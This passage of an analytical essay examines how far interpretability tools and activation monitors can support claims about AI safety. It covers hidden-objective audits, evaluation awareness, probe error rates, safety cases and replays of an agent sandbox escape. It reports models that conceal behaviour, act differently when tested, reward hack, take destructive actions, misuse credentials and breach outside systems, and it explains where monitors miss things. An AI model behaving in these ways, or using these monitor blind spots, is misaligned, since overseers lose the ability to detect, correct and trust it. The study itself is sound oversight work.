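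The researchers can also edit a description to test it. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. They then pushed the original activation in the direction of the difference:

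Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original), and h becomes h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often wrote "mouse" or "house", though the change worked cleanly only about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that affects what the model writes. In a live audit, nobody runs this test on every sentence of every description.

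#### Results on the auditing benchmark

To measure whether NLAs help an audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with the hidden objective and replaced the human teams with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent had no access to the training data, NLAs raised its success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%. They also raised the success rate when the agent could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, because it found the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

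Succeeding without the training data is an advance on the game of 2025, but the test's design makes it weaker evidence about real audits. The NLA began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it had already learned the contents of the invented documents. Some of its descriptions named the fictional study behind those documents, even in response to ordinary questions. These descriptions could come from the copy's memory of the documents instead of the activation it was reading, and the researchers acknowledge that an NLA can in principle infer more than the activation contains.

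The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors there. An NLA at a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual errors but never reward models. In a real audit, nobody has earlier work to guide the choice of layer. The NLA for Opus 4.6 also read a layer two-thirds of the way through.

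The third detail is that the researchers changed how reports were graded. They thought an earlier grader had given too little credit to reports based on the model's internals, so they added a rule that credited such evidence. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. The change is reasonable, but it favours the method being tested.

#### Plausible but false descriptions

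Descriptions often contain false claims, and they do so at about the same rate as training continues, even though the reconstructed activations improve. To find out which claims deserve more trust, the researchers had another model check claims about the input text. Claims about a general theme were true more often than claims about a name or a quotation. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

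All these checks test claims about the text, but an audit depends on claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody has measured how often those are false. The two kinds of claim may go wrong in different ways. For example, an NLA might often be right that a passage is about an exam but often wrong that the model suspects the exam is a trick.

The tests did ease one concern, that the two copies might develop a private code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. If they had, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French should have ruined the reconstruction, but it made little difference.

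### Reading evaluation awareness

Developers have particular reason to want internal evidence about evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's finding that awareness rose steadily during Claude Opus 4.5's reinforcement learning. It adds that Anthropic accidentally trained two later models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, against their chain of thought, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, what these models write about being tested is a poor guide to how often they suspect it.

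Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, used the NLA to describe the activation at each, and asked another model whether the description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as aware. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test.

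The counting rule affects these figures a lot. If signs of awareness appear at a fraction q of the tokens, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

If a grader's errors are independent, one that wrongly sees awareness in 1 description in 1,000 will mark about 5% of transcripts as aware, and one that does so in 1 in 100 will mark about 39%. The researchers estimated the error rate from 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding. Two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation score only slightly above 5% may reflect no awareness at all.

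The rule can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 stated that it suspected a test in more cases than the NLA detected any suspicion, because the statement took up a small part of a long response and the randomly chosen tokens usually fell outside it.

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers looked at whether the readings moved in the expected direction. The readings were higher on tests than in ordinary use. They fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations where the researchers had rewritten the prompts to be more realistic, though several of the differences were within noise. They also rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when the researchers weakened it. These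 results make it likely that the readings track the model's awareness of being tested. The readings can be used to compare tests, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

#### What a rate refers to

Published rates for Claude Mythos Preview count different things and are easy to confuse. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model's remarks about being tested rose by about 30% compared with Opus 4.6. This doesn't mean that 30% of transcripts contained such remarks, and the figure leaves out awareness that the model didn't express. According to the notes, Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and changes in their wording than to any large change in how the model reasons about tests.

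The same care is needed with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a score of 6 requires more than evaluation awareness, because the judge must also find that the readings connect that awareness to something the model chose to do.

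Taken literally, the 43% figure means that the model's suspicion affected its behaviour in that share of the transcripts. A judge reading descriptions of activations can't establish this causal claim. To do that, the investigators would have to change the suspicion in each case and see whether the model's choice changed. The rise from 32% to 43% is better evidence than either figure alone, provided that Anthropic used the same tools and the same judge throughout.

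cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The missing estimate matters more than the 43%. Suppose the model misbehaved in 2% of all transcripts, and suppose it would never misbehave when it suspected a test. If the 43% were otherwise like the rest, the rate without any suspicion would be 2% / 0.57, or about 3.5%. But if the model is more careless when it thinks nothing is real, the rate in ordinary use could be below 2%. And if it mostly recognises the scenarios with the strongest temptation, 3.5% could be far too low.

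Models that reason about being tested don't necessarily behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being tested or graded, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they underestimated how often the models respected warnings.

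### Suppressing the awareness

Investigators can try to measure the effect directly, by weakening the model's representation of being tested and running the same test again. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded activations on a prompt which stated that the model was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt that did not. The difference between them gives a direction v. The researchers then subtracted a small multiple of v from the activations at every layer while the model responded:

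h becomes h − s·v

The strength s must be large enough to reduce awareness but small enough to leave the model coherent. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic tested nine evaluations with strengths up to a tenth of the typical activation size. On six of them, written and NLA-measured awareness were both already close to zero. On the other three, both fell steadily as the strength increased.

Anthropic used internal evidence in 2025 when deciding whether to release Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often said during tests that it seemed to be in one. When researchers suppressed its representations of tests and of fake scenarios, it misbehaved more in some of the evaluations. Anthropic still judged it safer than its predecessors and released it. In 2026, suppression in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and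 released that model too.

Both models may have behaved well partly because they knew they were being watched, but the same result could arise in other ways. A direction computed from two prompts contains everything that differs between them. Being tested is associated with being judged, suspicion and thinking about rules, so the researchers may have weakened the models' caution along with their awareness of being tested. A model that is less suspicious of a strange email might help the sender simply because it no longer notices the danger.

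Pushing a model's activations in any direction, even a random one, can also make it behave worse. Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of normal runs, 6% of runs when researchers suppress awareness, and 4% when they push equally hard in random directions. Without the random pushes for comparison, the researchers would attribute the whole rise of five percentage points to suppressed awareness. Only two of those points are specific to that direction, and even they could come from the model becoming less cautious.

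Finding no change is no easier to interpret, because some awareness may have remained. A critic of an earlier Anthropic assessment pointed out that the researchers had steered only the middle layer, and thought that steering several layers might remove awareness completely. Steering every layer, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, addresses that objection but also disturbs more of the model's computation.

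The most useful check would be whether a method that doesn't alter the activations gives the same result. If behaviour worsens both when researchers suppress the model's awareness of being tested and when they instead make the scenario more realistic, it is much less likely that the suppression worsened behaviour by reducing caution or disrupting the model generally. However, realistic scenarios are getting harder to build. OpenAI reports that one generation of models may easily recognise test environments that looked real to the previous one, and that inconsistent simulated tool results can reveal that even tasks copied from real use are tests.

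### What the system cards conclude

A system card reports how a developer tested a new model and what it found. In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic presented interpretability as an experiment and tried attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). By November, interpretability had become routine. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 draws on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

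The internal findings in these cards are often unfavourable to the model. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. If that is correct, explaining the rules to the model more clearly may not help much. Anthropic learned something about the cause from these analyses, but it had observed the actions without reading any activations.

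The cards give other grounds for their overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 relies mainly on the finding that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond an existing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies mainly on the findings that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning properties. The finding about concerning properties sums up a whole assessment, so internal readings may have contributed to it.

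In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which could be observed without interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later that month, kept the estimate at "low" and referred to the company's August risk report.

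For Mythos 5.2 the estimate is again "low", partly on the argument that the model isn't good enough at covert action. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a news report in Macedonian, quotes the card's statement that the model is better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when overseers can't see its reasoning. Anthropic nonetheless considers the model's absolute performance on new tests of covert action low enough to support claims that depend on detecting harmful actions when the stakes are high. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends measuring such abilities. It argues that if a model can often detect an audit and then hide its aims, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence. Developers therefore need to know how well the model could hide them. But these tests measure behaviour, and a model that recognises them could perform below its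 ability.

Evaluation awareness also makes the best-looking results harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and it could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Its output also mentions suspicion of a test more often than the other models' output does. Suspicion could explain some of the improvement, though Opus 5.5 did nearly as well, at 3.3%, with a lower awareness score. Comparing the tasks where internal readings showed suspicion with those where they didn't would help to distinguish the effect of suspicion from a real improvement in behavior.

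OpenAI relies less on internal readings. It describes measuring alignment in three ways: fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. None of these requires reading activations, although the probes in its internal monitoring may have selected some of the transcripts it observes. Its clearest decision against a release also rested on behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had problems staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done.

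OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't establish that, since nobody has measured how much the added awareness affected them, but his argument is a fair reason not to conclude from similar scores that the two models are equally safe.

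Anthropic's cards cite internal evidence, but none of the conclusions above depends on it, since the stated arguments about capability, incidents and covert action remain without it. In the assessments, this evidence has mainly lowered confidence in the behavioural tests. For example, Help Net Security reports Anthropic's view that the suspicion shown by Mythos 5.2 makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. Without a rule fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell what internal finding would have stopped a release.

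### How much weight can it bear?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants interpretability to play a much larger role in release decisions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he described the long-term goal as a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again. He expected such tests to become a key part of releasing the most capable models, and wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He cited the auditing game as early practice.

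Internal evidence could help in a release decision because behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a model with hidden aims has reason to behave well during them. A method that could read those aims directly would not depend on catching the model misbehaving.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued against this hope a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubts that any current approach, whether it examines activations or only behaviour, will give high confidence that a very capable model is not deceptive. SAEs miss some concepts and distort others, and researchers have no complete account of a model to check their findings against. An investigator who finds no sign of deception therefore can't tell whether there is none or the tools missed it. Nanda still wants interpretability as one of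 several imperfect layers of defence, because it can catch some problems the others miss.

The auditing benchmark allows a rough calculation of the difference between finding something and finding nothing. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden objective, that an investigation finds it 15% of the time, and that it wrongly reports one in 1% of sound models. Only the 15% comes from a real test. Then:

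P(hidden objective, given a report of one) = (0.10 × 0.15) / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 63%

P(hidden objective, given no report) = (0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 8.7%

A report that a model has a hidden objective raises the probability that it has one from 10% to 63%, which easily justifies delaying a release while people look for confirmation. An investigation that finds nothing lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.7%. Ten such investigations would lower it to about 2.4% if their errors were independent, but ten agents reading the same layer with the same NLA will tend to miss the same things.

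On current evidence, Nanda is right about what an audit can rule out. The progress from the game of 2025 to NLAs, which can sometimes find the cause without the training data, supports Amodei's argument about what the tools could become. His comparison with medicine has a weakness, because developers who keep retraining a model until the scan looks clean may remove the signs that the scan detects and leave the problem in place. To keep the scan useful as a test, they would have to keep at least some readings out of training decisions.

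Amodei and Nanda have since moved closer on practice. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei treats interpretability as one of several defences, particularly valuable because it might show what a model would do in situations nobody can test directly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering models to work on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Both works cite the suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a useful application of interpretability. That experiment gave Anthropic a reason to doubt a reassuring test result, and neither running it nor using its results required a scan that finds most problems.

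## Writing an assurance claim the measurements support

In 2024, Anthropic built simple probes that predicted when "sleeper agent" models would misbehave, with AUROCs above 99%. Researchers had deliberately trained these models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to pursue a harmful goal. The probes needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, because they learned from generic pairs, such as the model answering yes and answering no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The 99% figure is accurate, but it would give very little support to a developer's claim that its deployed models are adequately overseen.

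### From a test score to an overseen deployment

Five more things have to be true, and each needs its own evidence:

| What has to be true | Evidence for it | What activations contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The test resembles live traffic | Recall measured on labelled cases from the live service | A warning, if live scores are spread differently from test scores |
| The threshold holds | False alarms counted on fresh harmless cases since the last change to the model | The scores |
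| The monitor covers all relevant traffic | A list of everything the model runs on, compared with the monitor's logs | Nothing |
| People act on alarms in time | Timed drills with planted alarms | Nothing |
| The harms that matter are among those the monitor detects | A list of harms drawn up without reference to the monitor, checked against past incidents | Sometimes a lead for investigators |

A probe can't score a conversation that never reaches it, and its scores don't show whether anyone was at work to read the alarm. Even for the first two rows, someone has to label the cases without relying on the probe.

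An operator can put most of the table into one formula:

share of serious harm stopped = C × K × R × T

Here C is the share of serious harm that happens in traffic the monitor covers, and K is the share of that harm that belongs to the kinds the monitor targets. R is the monitor's recall for those kinds on live traffic, and T is the share of the resulting alarms that lead someone to intervene in time. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% on its test set but 75% on live traffic. If C is 90%, K is 60% and T is 80%, the monitor stops about 32% of the serious harm. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores any harm outside the monitor's target that it happens to catch. But a developer who publishes only the 90% recall leaves readers to assume that the other factors are close to 1.

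The false positive rate affects T even though it isn't in the formula. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for everything it monitors. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Pages for other traffic go out during working hours, and pages for internal use of Codex are switched off.

C is easy to overestimate because operators tend to measure coverage as a share of traffic. If a monitor covers 90% of traffic and harm is ten times as common in the other 10%, it covers only 47% of the harm. The July attack on Hugging Face was an extreme case. It began during internal cybersecurity evaluations on which OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, so their recall there was zero. OpenAI's technical report on the incident argues that the company's production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe, and that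 may well be true.

According to Diario TI, outside reviewers found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It covers most workloads for somewhat less capable models. An assurance claim about those models would need to state the share of workloads covered and list the exceptions.

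K is the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of harms. Booth notes that Goodfire's internal signals capture only the concepts that researchers have already catalogued. An operator can estimate K roughly by taking incidents found by other means and checking how many fall within the monitor's written target. For example, OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A monitor for sandbox escapes would target one of those four. This estimate can be biased, because the incidents people discover may differ from those they miss, but a low share is a clear warning that K is low.

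### What a safety case records

A safety case arranges an argument so that readers can find its weak points. The main claim goes at the top, the claims that together imply it go underneath, and each of those rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Authors also list the known ways the argument could fail. For a monitor, the five rows of the table would form one branch, and other branches would cover the model's training, sandbox and permissions. With this layout, a developer will notice misplaced evidence, such as "AUROC above 99%" listed under "people act on alarms in time".

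The arrangement of the claims also affects how confident a reader should be. In the monitoring branch, all five claims have to hold. If a developer is 90% confident in each and the doubts are independent, it should be only 59% confident that all five hold. The branches for separate safeguards can back each other up, so a weakness in one matters less if the others don't share it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Much of the evidence on coverage and response would come under operational practices, where activations add little. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can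 soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Six weeks later, the company was using the term for a working requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. Every research workload that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an ID, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room marks the job's ID as terminated and refuses all its further requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

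OpenAI says that a job stops within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop it. That is a good claim for a safety case because engineers can test it directly and repeatedly. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. In the September incident, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began reviewing the alert, so stopping the job would have been a small part of the total response time. The link to an approved safety case is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an unsound argument can be approved. Given what OpenAI wrote in September, an approved case may fall well short of what an aviation regulator would expect.

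A safety case also goes out of date. OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The monitoring can change faster than the models. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described new monitoring that ran activation classifiers on every token. OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the design that OpenAI published in October, frontier reinforcement learning skips the activation probes. If both accounts are accurate, a safety case from August that relied on activation monitoring of those runs would have described a missing safeguard within three months, even if the runs were better monitored by then.

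### Goodfire's monitor on Kimi K3

In October 2026, a Goodfire monitor for the open-weight model Kimi K3 reportedly caught 93% of bad sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. A month earlier, Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which is about models getting high scores by cheating instead of doing the task, so a bad session is presumably one in which the model cheated.

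This is a better claim than an AUROC because it covers a named model and includes both error rates for a defined alarm unit. But if one session in 1,000 is bad, then in a million sessions the monitor would catch 930 of the 1,000 bad ones and flag 54,945 harmless ones. Under 2% of its alarms would be correct, and reviewers would go through about 60 alarms, or three hours of reading, for each bad session they found. To make half the alarms correct, Goodfire would have to cut the false positive rate from 5.5% to about 0.09%.

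During training, however, cheating can be very common. Booth describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and an answer file they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. If half of all sessions are bad, 94% of this monitor's alarms are correct, and a developer could reasonably let software act on them. The same two error rates could therefore support a strong claim about a training run but only a very weak one about a public service.

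They also limit what anyone can learn by counting alarms. If r is the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of bad sessions is:

share of bad sessions = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the monitor flags 20% of sessions in a training run, the formula gives (0.20 − 0.055) / (0.93 − 0.055), or about 17% bad sessions. That estimate is useful, and small errors in the false positive rate, f, would hardly change it. But if the monitor flags 5.6% of sessions on a public service, the formula gives 0.11%, and small errors in f matter a great deal. The estimate rises to 0.68% if f is really 5.0% on that service, and falls to zero if f is 5.6%. An operator could therefore use the monitor to follow a common problem through training, but not to show that a problem is rare.

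Before relying on the 93%, a customer should also ask how many bad sessions the test contained and who judged them to be bad. If there were 100, the true recall could be between about 86% and 97%. It also matters whether the test included harmless sessions that resemble cheating, such as those in which a programmer asked the agent to edit the code's tests.

The title of Goodfire's September work claims that models know they are cheating, but the summary reports only an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. That signal is enough for monitoring. To support the title's claim, researchers would have to rule out other explanations for the signal, as they would for any claim about deception.

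On these numbers, the monitor makes a good first stage. If one session in 1,000 is bad, it would send about 5.6% of sessions to a more expensive reviewer and miss 7% of the bad ones. An operator could defend that claim for Kimi K3 on sessions like those in the test. "Our monitor catches 93% of cheating" leaves out the false alarms, the model and the kind of sessions, and readers need all of these to judge the claim.

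### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and then replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors running. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after that point. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

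The replay is worth doing as a regression test, in which software engineers repeat the conditions that caused a fault after fixing it and check that it doesn't return. If the new monitors had missed the one incident that everyone at OpenAI had studied, nobody should have trusted them with anything else. Their success shows that the present system can recognise a recording of that incident.

It shows much less about other incidents. Suppose that OpenAI had chosen one incident at random from all those it will ever face and had tested monitors built without any knowledge of it. A single success would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a recall below 5%. To claim a recall of at least 90% with the same confidence, the company would need to detect 29 such incidents out of 29, because:

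0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The real test was easier than that because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the people who built the monitors knew what they had to detect. Testing a probe on its own training examples has the same flaw. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's target in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. In the replay, the alert took about 30 minutes, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it set the target.

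The July attack was also conspicuous. Goodfire describes a collective of hundreds of agents, and Diario TI reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Catching one agent that quietly does something it shouldn't may be much harder, and the replay provides no evidence about that case.

A replay of an attack also doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitors raise on an ordinary day. OpenAI concluded that staff would have had time to respond, but that depends on people as well as software, and the replay tests only the software. Under the paging rules that Diario TI describes, an alert from an evaluation might not wake anyone. If it came at six on a Friday evening, it would wait 63 hours for staff who start at nine on Monday, more than twice the 30 hours that the monitors seemed to gain in the replay. The attack on Hugging Face did run over a weekend, from Saturday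 11 July to Monday 13 July. OpenAI is working on automating its 30-minute pause rule, which would largely solve the problem of waiting for staff.

The press accounts credit the alert to the system as a whole, so the replay is not evidence that activation probes would have caught the agents. A reviewer model reading the agents' messages and commands may have been enough.

OpenAI's live detection of the September escape is better evidence, because the builders could not have prepared for that particular event. But people know about the escape because the monitoring worked. If the monitors had missed an escape that caused no visible damage, nobody would know about it. One known detection is therefore not enough to calculate recall, the fraction of all escapes that the monitors catch, because the total number of escapes is unknown.

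OpenAI could make its replays much more informative by freezing the monitors, waiting for new incidents to come to light by other means, and replaying those. It could also ask people who haven't seen the monitors to simulate many kinds of attack, then publish how many the system caught and how many false alarms it raised on normal work. The company already tests with simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but according to Diario TI it has not published the detection rates. It does report that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, but acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimising the monitoring instructions for Sol.

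For now, the replay supports a claim such as "Our October monitors raise an alert on a recording of the July incident about 30 minutes after the first escape." This doesn't show that our monitoring would catch the next incident.

### What silence shows

A monitor with a measured recall can give real reassurance about a single session. Suppose the error rates reported for Goodfire's monitor are right and one session in 1,000 is bad. If the monitor stays silent, the chance that the session is bad falls to:

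(0.001 × 0.07) / (0.001 × 0.07 + 0.999 × 0.945) ≈ 1 in 13,500

This depends entirely on the 93% recall. Suppose the model has found a new way to cheat, and the monitor flags those sessions at the same 5.5% rate as harmless ones. The absence of a flag then leaves the probability of this kind of cheating unchanged. An operator who sees no flag cannot tell from that alone whether the 93% recall applies.

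Long periods without alarms have the same weakness. If N serious incidents occur and the monitor catches each one independently with probability r, the chance that it catches none is (1 − r)ᴺ. The table shows the largest number of incidents that could have occurred in a year without a correct alarm, if an operator rules out any outcome with a probability below 5%.

| Recall for that kind of incident | Incidents that a silent year can't rule out |
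|---|---|
| 93% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| Unknown | Any number |

A monitor's recall for one kind of harm doesn't carry over to another. A developer may know that its monitor catches 93% of cheating on coding tests but have no idea what share of sabotage it catches. A year without alerts would then be good evidence about cheating but no evidence about sabotage. If the developer writes "we have detected no sabotage", most readers will think the model didn't sabotage anything, when the statement only means that the monitor didn't flag any.

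The usual remedy is to measure recall on planted cases, and OpenAI expects its auditing agents to help. These agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and the company can then check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misbehavior. OpenAI hopes to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. However, recall measured this way applies only to failures that an auditor managed to provoke.

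When a model stops behaving badly, it may only have become better at hiding the behaviour. OpenAI makes this point in its work on scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The company hoped to resolve the ambiguity with tools that reveal what motivates a model, but if developers use a probe's readings in training, those readings become ambiguous too. Booth reports that Goodfire used a probe this way in November, to penalise cheating during training, and that this sharply reduced the cheating. So far Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. If the probe detects no cheating after such training, that can't show the cheating has stopped, so Goodfire would need a different measure, such as a record of whether the model opened the answer file.

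OpenAI avoids part of this problem by not letting its monitors affect training. When a training example triggers a monitor, the company neither changes the model's reward nor removes the example, according to Diario TI. It had found in earlier work that penalising a model for what its chain of thought reveals can teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. A developer that wants others to accept a lack of alerts from a monitor as evidence should state whether it has trained the model on that monitor's readings.

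### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose the online shop that wants to catch false refund statements tells its customers, "We monitor the model's internal reasoning for deception." This claims more than the shop has measured. "Monitor" could mean anything from storing a score to holding back a reply. "The model" could be any version, including one the shop has never tested. A probe doesn't follow reasoning, and the shop's labels came from its refund ledger, which can't show that the assistant meant to deceive anyone. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly, and the shop is offering a guarantee without mentioning what it doesn't understand.

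The shop's tests do support a longer statement. The dates, version numbers and working arrangements here are invented, and the error rates come from the shop's earlier test plan:

> From 1 December 2026, an activation monitor (version 4) checks replies about refunds in our English-language website chat, which runs on version 2.1 of our model, before customers see them. It is meant to detect false statements about refunds, such as a wrong date or amount, and does not cover telephone calls, email or other languages. In November we tested it on chats that we had checked against our payment records. It flagged 34 of the 38 conversations that contained a false refund statement, so it probably catches between 75% and 97% of conversations like these. We set the threshold on 1,000 correct conversations and are 95% confident that the monitor flags no more than 1% of correct conversations. When it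 raises an alarm, our software holds the reply until an employee has checked the payment record. Between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. this took less than ten minutes in 19 of 20 unannounced drills; at other times the customer gets an answer the next morning. The software also holds the reply if the monitor fails or returns no valid score. We have not measured how well the monitor detects other false statements. We cannot conclude from an alarm that the assistant intended to mislead anyone, or from the absence of one that a reply is correct. We have not used the monitor's scores to train the assistant. Each month we check 500 unflagged conversations against our payment records and publish the number of errors we find. This statement expires on 1 March 2027. If we change the model, its instructions or the monitor before then, the statement will not apply until we have repeated the tests.

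Few customers will read all of this, so the shop may want a short version for its website: "Software checks our assistant's replies about refunds and misses some errors. If a refund matters to you, check your bank statement." The long version is for people deciding whether to rely on the monitor. If the shop handles 20,000 refund conversations a month and 40 contain a false statement, these readers can calculate that the monitor will probably catch about 36, could miss as many as 10, and could delay up to about 200 customers whose answers were correct.

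## Who can check the claim, and what the law asks

The online shop could back up its long statement because it ran its own model and had its own payment records. Most shops rent a model that runs on a developer's servers. They can still check every refund date, but they can't test their supplier's claims about an activation monitor.

### Access by role

| Role | Can it read activations? | What it can check for itself |
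|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, for every version of the model | Everything, though it is judging its own work |
| Operator of an open-weight model | Yes, on its own hardware | A monitor's error rates on its own traffic |
| Customer of a hosted model | Usually not | Replies, tool calls, logs, and whether promised alerts arrive |
| Outside assessor | Only if the developer agrees | Whatever the agreement covers |

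An operator of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can test a monitor on exactly the traffic it cares about. It also carries more of the responsibility, because if it doesn't monitor the model, probably nobody does. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that OpenAI gave up its ability to enforce safeguards or revoke access when it released two models under a permissive licence.

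Most of the teams' success in Anthropic's auditing game came from access to the training data, which developers often don't publish with a model's weights. A few models do come with their training data. Ai2, a research institute, makes its post-training data and tools fully open, and reports that Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. With a hosted model, an outsider would need the developer's help to do this.

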